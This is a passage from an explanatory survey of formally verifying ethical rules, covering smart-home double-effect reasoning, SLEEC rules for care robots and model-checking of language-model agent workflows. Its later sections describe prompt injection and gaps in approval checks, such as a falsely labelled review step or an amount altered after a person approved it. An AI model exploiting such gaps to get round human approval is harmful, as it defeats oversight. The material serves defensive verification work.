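The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. Mechanisms state what follows from them:

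- The lights are on if the system turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the system attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

The printed model omits a further mechanism, that fire puts danger in the house, which appears in the slides of a talk by Dennis (2023), *Verifiable Machine Ethics*. The model assigns a utility of −1 to the lights being on, because they use resources, and +10 to people being safe. It lists no other utilities, so the discussion below counts everything else as zero. The model also records the intended effect of each action. Turning on the lights is intended to result in the lights being on, and an evacuation attempt is intended to make people leave the house.

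Under the principle as Juno implements it, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No negative consequence is the causal means of a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that come true add up to more than zero.

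Condition 4 requires a test for causes. HERA uses the "but-for" test, under which x causes y if both are true and y would have been false if x had been false. To apply it, HERA sets x to false, disconnects the mechanism that normally determines x, and recalculates everything else.

Suppose the house is on fire at night and the system both turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation. Because the lights are on, people can see, so they leave and are safe. If "lights on" is set to false, people can't see, so they don't leave, and because there is danger in the house they are not safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of their safety. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, so condition 4 forbids the plan.

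Juno considers each action alone, both together, and neither. The table works out all four cases at night and adds an evacuation by day.

| Option during a fire | Consequences | Total utility | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights only, night | people can see but stay | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Evacuation only, night | nobody can see, nobody leaves | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Both, night | people see, leave and are safe | 9 | 2, 3, 4 |
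| Neither, night | nobody leaves | 0 | no action to judge |
| Evacuation only, day | people leave and are safe | 10 | 3 |

Lindner and colleagues explain that the principle does not apply to refraining from action, which has no direct consequences in their models. When HERA permits no action, Juno does nothing, so the residents stay in the burning house.

Dennis and Fisher trace the failure to condition 4, but the model as printed also fails on conditions 2 and 3. Condition 2 fails whenever the system turns on the lights, because the model lists the lights being on as intended and gives it a negative utility. Condition 3 fails for every action. Safety is the only consequence with a positive utility, and the model does not list it as the intention behind anything. Even in daylight, when an evacuation would save everyone at no cost, the printed model forbids it. (The formula printed for condition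 2 is stricter than its wording and requires a utility above zero, so on that reading the daytime evacuation breaks condition 2 as well.)

These additional failures may come from simplifying the model for print, but they are easy mistakes to make. Dennis and colleagues had noticed in 2021 that users found it difficult to specify the goals of each action. For Juno's Kantian reasoner, they let users list goals for the whole system, and Juno assigns each goal to any action that causes it. If the double-effect model used the same method, with safety as the system's goal, then together turning on the lights and evacuating would meet conditions 2 and 3, and only condition 4 would forbid the combination, as Dennis and Fisher describe.

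Condition 4 would still have a perverse effect. It would allow the system to evacuate the house with all the lights on during the day, because people can see without them and so the lights do not cause their escape. But it would forbid the system from turning the lights on at night, when people need them.

### A correct program with the wrong rules

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification describes the system people want. The smart home's reasoner would pass verification even if the house did nothing during a fire, because Juno provably either performs actions that HERA has judged permissible or falls back on doing nothing.

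Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample to some researchers' argument that explicit ethical rules need no further checks because stakeholders can read and approve them, making the system correct by construction. Each line of the smart home's model looks reasonable: electricity has a cost, safety matters far more, and people need light to find their way out. The problem appears only when someone traces the chain from the lights to the escape and compares it with condition 4. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions themselves, and they expect that many people without training in this kind of reasoning would also miss the problem.

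Their answer is to check scenarios in which people agree on the right action. For the smart home, the 2021 study had already used a formula of this kind:

G(B fire ⇒ F D evacuate)

Here B means "the agent believes", as it did for the aircraft, and D means that the agent has attempted the action. The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate. AJPF examined every combination of contexts, such as day, night and fire, and every sequence of changes between them. The formula held for an agent that maximised total utility and for one that followed Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. An agent that refused to evacuate at night would fail this check, and the developers would get a counterexample in which the agent believes there is a fire at night but never attempts to evacuate.

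The formula sets no deadline, so a home that started the evacuation an hour after detecting the fire would satisfy it. Scenario checks also depend on someone thinking of the right scenario. In the slides, Dennis recommends both individual case studies and general checks for overriding safety concerns and legal constraints.

Ethical theories can disagree even about minor matters. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a home shortly before Christmas, where a mother has not yet wrapped her presents. A video game would keep her child quiet, but the model counts playing it as bad for the child. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game, which frees the mother to watch her favourite television show. The Kantian choice is to turn on the game and remind her about the presents, because the wrapping benefits the child. The doctrine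 of double effect requires the home to do nothing, since the other options use something bad as a means to something good. A model checker cannot choose among these theories, only confirm that the home follows the one its owner picks.

The Juno researchers could not agree on how to resolve the fire example, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards changing the model to treat resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to "electricity consumed". Setting that to false leaves the lights on and the people safe, so the electricity is a side effect rather than a means. Doing both actions still scores 9 and now passes condition 4. Condition 3 would still fail in the printed model until somebody listed safety as an intention.

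The default model in the 2021 paper already attaches the −1 to electricity. But small disutilities can cause the same problem elsewhere. Dennis's slides also give leaving the house a utility of −1. Leaving is the means to safety, so that value would rule out an evacuation even by day. The 2021 case study avoids this by setting the utility of leaving to zero during a fire.

Assigning the harm to a later consequence can also make the rules too permissive. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that gets an elderly man to exercise, which improves his health, by telling him it will go to the junkyard unless he does. They give his false belief a utility of −1 and his health +5, and double effect forbids the lie because the false belief motivates him. If a developer instead gave the false belief a utility of zero and assigned the −1 to a later loss of trust, the same five conditions would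 permit the lie. The change seems right in the electricity example, since nobody objects to the light itself. The developer still has to decide where the harm lies, because HERA accepts either assignment.

### Rules with "when", "then" and "unless"

The smart home's developers wrote down utilities and used a theory to derive the verdicts. Developers can instead write the verdicts directly, as rules for particular situations. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, are one example. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and can call for help after a fall or a fire.

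To write the rules, ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others start from a principle such as autonomy. They choose something observable to stand for it, such as the user's assent, and match that to something the robot can do, such as recognise a spoken answer. Paraphrased, three of the resulting rules are:

- **Mealtime rule:** when it is mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
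- **Smoke rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall rule:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

The "when" part names an event, such as the alarm. The "unless" part, called a defeater, usually refers to a measure, a value the robot can look up when needed, such as whether the user assents.

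A rule can have several defeaters, and the last one that applies takes priority. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes a healthcare robot that opens the curtains on request. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why. If the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

Earlier formalisations translated "unless" as "or", which is ambiguous when a rule has two exceptions. One translation requires at least one of three statements to be true: the curtains are open, the user is undressed, or the user is distressed. Another requires both "open or undressed" and "open or distressed". If the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the robot satisfies the first translation and breaks the second. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* avoids this by giving each exception its own response, in a fixed order. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and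 Cultural Rules* (2023) also defines a precise logical form for these rules so that a robot can apply them with standard solvers.

### Rules that contradict each other

Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both. The smoke rule and the fall rule conflict, for example, because the user could fall and refuse help one minute before the smoke alarm sounds.

| Minutes after the fall | Event | Effect |
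|---|---|---|
| 0 | the user falls and does not assent | fall rule forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | the smoke alarm sounds | smoke rule requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | the smoke deadline passes | the robot has broken one rule or the other |

(The explanation that Calinescu and colleagues give refers to a ban of three minutes, while their printed rule says four. The rules conflict in both versions.)

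The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds immediately after the fall, the robot can wait out the ban and still call before the two minutes are up. A slow robot could still be unable to obey both rules if the alarm came first. If it delayed its call for 90 seconds after the alarm and the user then fell and refused help, the new ban would last beyond the smoke deadline. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this.

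The repair also reduces how long the user's refusal binds the robot, from four minutes to one. The stakeholders could instead have kept the four minutes and added an exception for smoke. Both versions are consistent, so a consistency check can't show which is better.

Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods for finding such problems. Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues developed one that translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. The model checker FDR then compares the rules in pairs. It detects conflicts and redundancies, where obeying one rule guarantees obeying another. For instance, a rule requiring a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant given the smoke rule.

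Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts. For example, one rule might forbid a call in the first minute after a fall, another might forbid it in the second minute, and a third might require a call within two minutes. A robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three. Nick Feng, Lina Marsso, Marsha Chechik and colleagues developed a method that checks the whole set at once, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the tool. It translates the rules into an extended first-order logic and uses a solver to determine whether any run satisfies them all. If none does, the tool analyses the solver's proof and highlights the rules responsible.

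The same method can detect rules that are too strict or too weak if stakeholders add statements of what the robot must still be able to do and what it must never do. For example, the ALMI robot must be able to summon help for an unconscious person. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the fall rule as written forbids the call when it is most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues restrict the exception to people who are responsive and do not assent. The robot must now also find out whether the person can respond, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?"

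Realistic rule sets are large enough that doing such checks by hand is tedious. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) covers sets ranging from 15 rules for a forest-protection system to 39 for ALMI, which form 741 pairs. The evidence on how well people can use the tool is more limited. *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders.

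A conflict can also arise when the user's wishes change. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applied the tool to a system that monitors patients' vital signs. The tool found a conflict between requirements that are each reasonable on their own. It arises only when a new consent profile, which permits only partial tracking, takes effect while the system is tracking a patient outdoors. The new profile forbids the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller gets stuck.

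### Checking the robot's design against the rules

Once the rules are consistent, engineers still have to show that the robot follows them. For ALMI, they describe the robot's behaviour in a diagram language called RoboChart, and a tool translates the diagrams into tock-CSP. A model checker can then compare the design with the rules.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker returns a counterexample in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call for help, although the user assents. The total of five minutes is one more than the fall rule allows. Because the rule has a deadline, it is a safety property, so this finite run is enough to show that the design violates it.

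Ordinary notions of conformance do not suit these rules because those notions do not distinguish what a robot does for its mission from how it learns about its surroundings. If a rule applies above a certain temperature, for example, the robot does not need its own thermometer, because it can get the reading from elsewhere. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore extended the comparison to treat measures separately. The check still assumes that the values of those measures are correct, so, like the proofs about the aircraft, it cannot catch a false input, such as a refusal misheard as agreement.

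Once a design passes, existing tools can generate code from it, which makes the robot's behaviour more likely to match the model. Hand-written safeguards can introduce new mismatches. Calinescu and colleagues describe a runtime guardrail for the revised fall rule that blocks the call unless the user assents or a higher-priority event, such as a smoke alarm, applies. This may just be loose wording, but a programmer who implemented it literally would again leave an unconscious person without help, which the revised rule was meant to prevent.

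None of these checks establishes that the rules are good, so researchers also ask people. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) submitted the rules of an assistive-care robot to academic experts, who judged whether they were understandable, complete, correct and aligned with the ethical concerns of the situation. The experts could also name missing rules. One suggested splitting a rule about greetings and privacy at the start of a training session into two, to give users more autonomy. A consistency check by a solver would not have prompted this change, since the original rule was not inconsistent. However, the experts specialised in fields such as formal verification, software engineering and the ethics of autonomous systems, and people who live with a care robot might object to different things. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*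 concludes that an ethical review of the entire system remains essential.

### What ought to happen and what always happens

Temporal logic describes what happens in a system's runs, not what ought to happen. The smart home ought to evacuate people from a night-time fire, even though none of its runs contains an evacuation. Conversely, every run of the consent agent ends by repeating Act or Stop for ever, but nobody has a duty to bring that about. If another driver cuts in front of a self-driving car and briefly makes a safe distance impossible, "it always keeps a safe distance" becomes false, but the car still ought to keep one.

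Deontic logic has operators for such statements. O p means that p is obligatory, P p that it is permitted, and F p that it is forbidden, which is the same as O ¬p. (This F is unrelated to the temporal operator F used above.) In the standard interpretation, O p is true if p holds in every acceptable course of events. The unacceptable ones remain in the model, so a checker can test whether the agent ever follows one.

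Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, use deontic and temporal operators to write rules for a system that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data. Spending may rise during a manic episode of bipolar disorder, for example. Their rules can be paraphrased as follows:

- Consent is valid only if the participant has the capacity to decide, is adequately informed and acts voluntarily.
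- After a participant withdraws, consent is invalid at all later times.
- The system must not collect or use data without valid consent.
- The system must not collect identifying data unless the research purpose requires it.
- If the system is responsible, it is fair, mitigates bias and does not discriminate.

A final condition says that an oversight agent is ethical only if every system it supervises satisfies these rules.

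Adedeji and colleagues translated the rules into ordinary logical constraints and gave them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Z3 found such values, so the rules are consistent. But in its solution the system collects no data, uses no data and records no withdrawals, and the oversight agent supervises nothing. The researchers acknowledge that this solution is vacuous, so they also tested specific scenarios. For each rule they added a violation, such as collecting data without valid consent, and each time Z3 found that no solution existed. They also confirmed that the rules permit data collection when all the requirements are met.

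The violation tests can reveal that a rule was mistyped or too weak to exclude the violation it was meant to exclude, but not whether a phenotyping system obeys the rules, because the constraints don't describe such a system's program. The rule against collecting data without consent was already among the constraints, so adding a statement that the system does this produces a contradiction, whatever any real program does. The translation also turned "the system must not" into "the system does not", which excluded every case in which the system fails in its duty. ALMI's engineers had to supply a RoboChart design before they could check whether the robot obeyed its rules.

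Consistent rules can also have loopholes. The rule on discrimination applies only to a system labelled "responsible". A system without the label can discriminate against participants and still satisfy all five rules, and an oversight agent that supervises it can still count as ethical. The withdrawal rule is too strict. It invalidates consent at every later time, so a participant who withdraws and then changes their mind can never validly consent again. A scenario check would expose both problems, but only if someone wrote scenarios for an unlabelled system and a returning participant.

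A person also has to decide whether several of the terms in the rules apply. A clinician may need to judge whether a participant has the capacity to consent, and the formulas do not define fairness or specify which of several competing measures of it to use. Adedeji and colleagues add that their framework does not evaluate whether the research purpose is justified, and that insurers or lenders could use the resulting mental health assessments to discriminate even if the system satisfied every formal fairness constraint.

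## Language-model agents whose workflow is checked before it runs

The aircraft, the smart home and the care robot each had a program or a set of rules that a checker could read. The decisions of an agent built on a large language model come from a trained network instead. The same request can produce different answers, and nobody has a formal model of what the network will write. But a checker can examine the ordinary software around the language model, which passes on its answers, calls tools and requests human approval.

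To check a workflow before it runs, researchers treat each call to the language model as a step that may return anything. Suppose an agent reads an invoice and the language model decides whether it is routine. The checker follows both branches rather than predicting the decision, much as AJPF tried every possible input to the aircraft's agent. If neither branch leads to a payment without an approval step, no answer from the language model can cause an unapproved payment, even if an attacker worded the invoice to manipulate it. The proof still holds if the language model is replaced, provided the surrounding workflow stays the same.

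Checking the workflow before it runs only works if the software enforces a fixed order of steps. If the language model can call any tool at any time, the formal model contains a transition from the language model directly to the payment tool, so the check fails.

### Extracting the graph

Many developers build agents with frameworks, software libraries that connect language-model calls, tools and human approvals into a workflow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the workflow from the framework and checks it before deployment. The tool supports four frameworks that describe workflows differently. LangGraph lists the steps and connections explicitly. CrewAI has a list of tasks and a setting that determines their order. AutoGen arranges agents in a group chat, where the order of speakers defines the workflow. Google's Agent Development Kit nests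 agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops.

Agentproof converts all of these into one kind of graph, whose nodes are steps, such as a language-model call, a tool, a human review or a router that chooses between branches, and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms that search the graph are standard. An older model checker such as SPIN could do the same job, but a developer would have to translate the workflow into SPIN's language by hand, which took about 60 lines for an eight-node email agent, while Agentproof needs a single function call.

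The tool makes six structural checks:

1. The entry has a route to every exit.
2. Every node that the entry can reach has a route to an exit.
3. Every node other than an exit leads somewhere.
4. Every edge out of a router is conditional.
5. The graph contains a human node, if the developer requires one.
6. Every tool node names its tools.

Most of these checks catch ordinary programming mistakes. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails would still go out, but normal-priority ones would go unsent without warning. The third check fails and prints the route to the dead end. A run-time check would detect the problem only when a normal-priority email arrived.

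The fifth check is the one that concerns human oversight, and it is weaker than it looks.

### A payment without approval

A payment agent might have five nodes: Start, Router, Human, Pay and End. A language model at Router decides whether an invoice needs approval. Human is the approval step, and Pay calls the payment tool.

- Start leads to Router.
- Router leads to Human or Pay.
- Human leads to Pay or End.
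- Pay leads to End.

The workflow passes all six checks even though the edge from Router to Pay lets the agent pay without asking anyone. Every node has a route to End, both edges out of Router are conditional, and Pay has a named tool. The fifth check passes because there is a human node somewhere in the graph.

Agentproof has an optional, stricter version of the fifth check. The developer lists the sensitive tools, and Agentproof deletes every human node and searches again from the entry. The search still gets from Start to Router to Pay, so the check fails and reports that path. If the developer removes the edge from Router to Pay, the search stops at Router and the check passes, because every remaining path to the payment tool goes through Human.

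The checker can also verify rules about the order of events by running the workflow and an automaton side by side, as in the verification of the consent agent. For the rule "no payment before human review", the automaton has the states "not reviewed", "reviewed" and "broken".

| Node | Condition on arrival | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not reviewed | Router |
| Router | not reviewed | Human, Pay |
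| Human | reviewed | Pay, End |
| Pay, from Human | reviewed | End |
| Pay, from Router | broken | End |
| End | reviewed or broken | none |

The search reaches seven of the fifteen possible node-condition pairs, counting End twice. One of them is Pay with "broken", so the workflow violates the rule.

Agentproof performs this kind of search, but a developer can't write this rule directly in its rule language. The language has seven forms, and its "until" form does not accept a negated event such as "no payment". For the approval of software releases, Xavier and colleagues give the rule "deploy -> F approve". Their automaton for this form reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval, although the formula appears to require an approval after every deployment. A workflow that deploys once therefore passes, whether it asks for approval afterwards or never asks. The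 five-node workflow with its shortcut would pass the corresponding rule for payments, since no path visits Pay twice. A developer who wants approval before payment needs the optional check.

### Eighteen workflows written for the test

Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows, covering tasks such as customer support, hiring and financial analysis. Five had structural defects (27 per cent, as the paper rounds it). Two had dead ends, and in a third, a group of brainstorming agents took turns with no route to an exit. A fourth had a wrongly labelled router, and the fifth had a tool node that named no tools. Ten of the 18 workflows (55 per cent) lacked a human node when the researchers required one.

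The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes, so these percentages measure whether the tool finds such faults, not how common they are in practice. Not all of the missing human nodes are faults, because a low-risk task may not need a reviewer. The paper reports one false alarm and a precision of 0.75 for this check, and leaves arguable cases out of the calculation. This implies that three of the ten were clear violations and six were arguable.

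The researchers also wrote 15 rules about the order of events and compared the exhaustive search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found every violation of a forbidden-tool or follow-up rule that the random runs found, and one they missed, an email draft with no human review after it.

The structural checks are fast enough for the 18 workflows, which had between 5 and 12 nodes each. They took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. State explosion hardly matters here because the graph records only which step the agent has reached, not the data it holds. The number of node-condition pairs to search is at most the number of nodes multiplied by the number of conditions in the automaton.

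Because Agentproof ignores the data, it follows every edge, including those that the agent could never take in practice. This can cause false alarms. For example, the stricter human check would reject the workflow even if the edge from Router to Pay were open only to invoices that a manager had approved the day before. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

### Plans that the agent writes for itself

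Some agents have no fixed workflow for a developer to check in advance, because the language model writes a new plan for each request. *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), checks each plan after the model writes it and before the agent carries it out.

It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that protects agents against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads. CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted documents but cannot call tools. An injected instruction can therefore corrupt a value, such as an email address, but not the plan. CaMeL records where each value came from and applies its security policies whenever the plan calls a tool.

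Those policies look at one call at a time, just before it happens. A rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated" concerns the whole plan. CaMeLoT checks such rules in four steps:

1. It parses the plan and turns it into a transition system, with states for points in the program.
2. It labels the states with the tools called so far and with the origin of each argument.
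3. It gives the transition system and the rules, written in computation tree logic, to the model checker nuXmv.
4. If a rule fails, it describes the counterexample to the privileged language model in plain English and asks for a new plan.

The cycle repeats until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out. No tool runs before then.

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a three-line plan. The agent reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined language model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message. The rule is

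AG(send_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "in every state on every path". The address came from the quarantined language model, so CaMeLoT marks it as tainted. The third line uses it as the recipient, and nuXmv returns the path that leads there.

CaMeLoT handles loops and branches as Agentproof does. It discards their conditions and lets the formal model repeat or leave a loop at any point. This keeps the number of states finite and preserves every possible violation, but it can block safe plans. For example, a loop over three alerts always ends after three rounds, but the formal model allows it to run forever. A rule that something must happen after the loop would then fail, unless the checker also assumes that loops end.

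The researchers first compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. They could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies as checks made before a plan runs, and most of the rest depended on facts known only at run time. In 22 of the 97 tasks they ran, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, passing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeL alone passed seven, and CaMeLoT alone passed nine, mostly because CaMeL also checks who is allowed to read a file. A plan that CaMeLoT accepts still has to satisfy CaMeL at run time. The tasks contained no injected instructions, so this experiment measures agreement between the two systems, not resistance to attack.

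To test rules about whole plans, the researchers wrote a scenario in which an agent investigates security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network. They wrote one safe plan, seven rules, and an unsafe variant of the plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

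Much still depends on the rules, as two details of the scenario show. The agent may close an alert as false, but one rule requires every plan to isolate the computer. This stops an attacker from talking the agent out of isolating an infected machine, but it also forbids the correct response to a false alarm. In addition, the plan that the researchers call safe requests approval from the incident-response team and isolates the computer on the next line, without looking at the reply. The approval rule checks only that the agent made the request, which is the same gap as in the consent agent. The approval tool might stop the plan after a refusal, but the formal model cannot show this because it treats tools as black boxes.

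CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, so that the checker tests whether the plan does what the user asked. Language models are weak at translating into formal languages. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore have the language model choose from ten fixed forms, such as "B only after A", and ordinary code produces the formula. Every formula produced this way was well formed, whereas a small language model that wrote its own formulas made at least one error in 85 of 97 tasks. The derived rules named exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks and correctly made an action conditional in three more, but in the remaining nine the checker would have compared the plan with the wrong requirement.

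With Agentproof, a regulator can get a verdict on the workflow before the agent is deployed. CaMeLoT's plans do not exist at that point, so the regulator can approve only the rules and the checker that will evaluate each plan.

### Assuming that every step succeeds

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about the language model. It describes each step of a workflow in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Each step has a precondition, which must hold before the step, and a postcondition, which should hold after it. The paper's library then proves that every precondition follows from what earlier steps have established.

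The proof assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the language model can carry out the step so that its postcondition holds. This assumption is called LLMExec. Under it, Lean can find workflows in which a step relies on something that no earlier step has established. Such a workflow may still produce a correct answer, but its description is incomplete. In one software-repair workflow, a step had to verify a bug fix using evidence from an earlier step, but it never received that evidence because the workflow ran each step without the preceding conversation.

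Such checks are useful for building agents that work. The researchers had a language model write 40 workflows, then picked three that passed verification and three that failed for each of two benchmarks. Five language models ran the selected workflows. On difficult programming tasks, the passing workflows solved 58.27 per cent and the failing ones 43.47 per cent. On questions about research papers, the figures were 36.60 and 27.53 per cent. The average gap is 11.94 percentage points, but it comes from only twelve workflows, which may also have differed in other ways. A language model also wrote the preconditions and postconditions. The researchers reviewed all 1,460 annotations by hand and found 36 errors, but correcting them changed no verdict.

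LLMExec's assumption is too strong for an ethical constraint. If a developer replaces the human reviewer in the payment workflow with a language model and gives that step the postcondition "the invoice is legitimate", Lean could prove that the agent pays only legitimate invoices, but only because the proof assumes that the reviewing step works. Wang and colleagues handle this by examining records of actual runs to find the step whose postcondition failed, but by then the payment has gone out.

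### Putting probabilities on the steps

Developers can measure how often the language model does its job, instead of assuming that it always does or that it may return anything. Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to every transition and calculates how likely a run is to break the rule. PRISM did this calculation for the robot that rescued people from a hole.

The simplest formal model of this kind is a discrete-time Markov chain, a finite set of states in which the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies such chains to the text that language models produce. If an agent also has choices, the model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent picks an action and the next state is then random. Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers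 Using Model Checking as an Oracle*, give the example of a slippery grid on which an agent moving right reaches the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise drifts sideways. A fixed policy, which determines the agent's choice in every state, reduces the decision process to a Markov chain. A model checker such as Storm can then compute the exact probability that a property holds, as *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

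In the payment workflow, if Router's decision is a free choice, the greatest possible probability of an unapproved payment is 1, because Router could always choose Pay. If Router instead sends one invoice in 1,000 directly to Pay, the probability is 0.1 per cent. If the reviewer also returns a fifth of invoices to Router for clarification, each return gives Router another chance to send the invoice directly to Pay. The probability x then satisfies x = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2 × x, which gives about 0.125 per cent. Model checkers solve equations like this for thousands of states at once.

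The result is exact only relative to the input probabilities. For a language-model agent, these usually come from counting recorded transitions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household agent with 184 recorded transitions that began in the kitchen with the stove off. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of its doing so is 31/184, or 16.85 per cent.

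Counting observed transitions gives poor probability estimates for rare events, which are often the ones that matter ethically. A transition that was never observed would get a probability of zero, and the checker would treat it as impossible. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to the count of every physically possible transition. If a state has four possible successors and 184 recorded departures, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5 per cent. That figure comes from the correction and the sample size, not from anything the agent did. Reliable estimates also need a lot of data. For a driving system, the researchers learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, which they described as well below what certification would require, because their aim was to give warnings at run time.

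A Markov chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. A language model reads the whole conversation, so an agent whose request the reviewer has refused twice may behave differently from one asking for the first time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two statistical tests that a chain must pass before anyone uses it. The timing test compares how long successful runs take with what the chain predicts, and the memory test checks whether the next step also depends on the previous state. On 15 simulated collections of runs in which it did, the timing test rejected none of the chains and the memory test rejected all of them. A chain can therefore match the timing of an agent's successes and still describe the agent wrongly. The method has not yet been tested on full records from standard agent benchmarks.

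### What 3,000 clean tests show

A company might skip the formal model and simply test the agent. Suppose it makes 3,000 independent runs under realistic conditions and sees no unapproved payment. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a higher failure rate would make it smaller still. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests.

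A deployed agent may handle 1,000 invoices in a week. If it fails once in every 1,000 uses on average, the chance of at least one unapproved payment that week is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot show that. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any failure in 1,000 uses is below 5 per cent, the company would need about 58,400 clean tests.

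The calculation assumes that runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if runs share a hidden condition, such as the same prompt template, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the independent formula gives. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 has a faulty configuration that makes every payment skip approval, and the others have no failures. The average failure rate is still 0.1 per cent, but a randomly chosen customer has a 99.9 per cent chance of 1,000 correct payments, while the customer with the faulty configuration has 1,000 failures. Hidden conditions also weaken the tests. If the company made all 3,000 runs with one correct configuration, they provide no evidence about the faulty one. And an attacker who finds a wording that triggers the shortcut will use it every time, however rarely the shortcut occurred in the tests.

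### What a passing graph leaves open

In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognises human nodes by looking for words such as "human" in their names, so it would mistake a genuine review step called "manager_approval" for a language-model call. The opposite error is more dangerous, since a step called "human_review" that actually asks another language model would satisfy even the stricter check. Xavier and colleagues plan to look instead for the markers LangGraph uses to pause a workflow, and they consider explicit labels from developers the most reliable solution. But even a correct label establishes only that the workflow stops and waits for a person, who might approve every request without reading it.

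Some frameworks also let an agent add other agents or alter the rules for moving between steps while the workflow is running. A new edge from Router to Pay would invalidate the proof, so Xavier and colleagues require either a new check after every change or a workflow that nobody can alter. An attacker who controls the software that builds and deploys the agent can bypass the check. CaMeLoT is less exposed to changes because it checks the same plan that CaMeL executes. Neither checker proves which language model is running or what a tool does to the outside world. Proofs of inference address the first, and the second requires an environment model.

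Checks at run time can cover some of what the graph omits, because they have access to the actual arguments of each call. *AgentLTL*, by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), compares every proposed tool call with the run so far and can block the call. But a rule that something must eventually happen cannot be broken until the run ends, when it is too late to block anything. CaMeLoT can reject a plan that opens an incident ticket and never closes it before the plan runs.

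The graph does not represent the content of messages. A person may approve a payment of €100, and the language model may then write €1,000 into the payment call. The agent still follows the path Start, Router, Human, Pay, End, and every check passes. CaMeLoT would raise an alarm if the amount came from an untrusted document and a rule forbade that, but it does not track the amount itself. Similarly, an agent that gives a customer a false reason for refusing a refund follows the same path as one that gives the true reason.

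## A secret controller proved to obey a public rule

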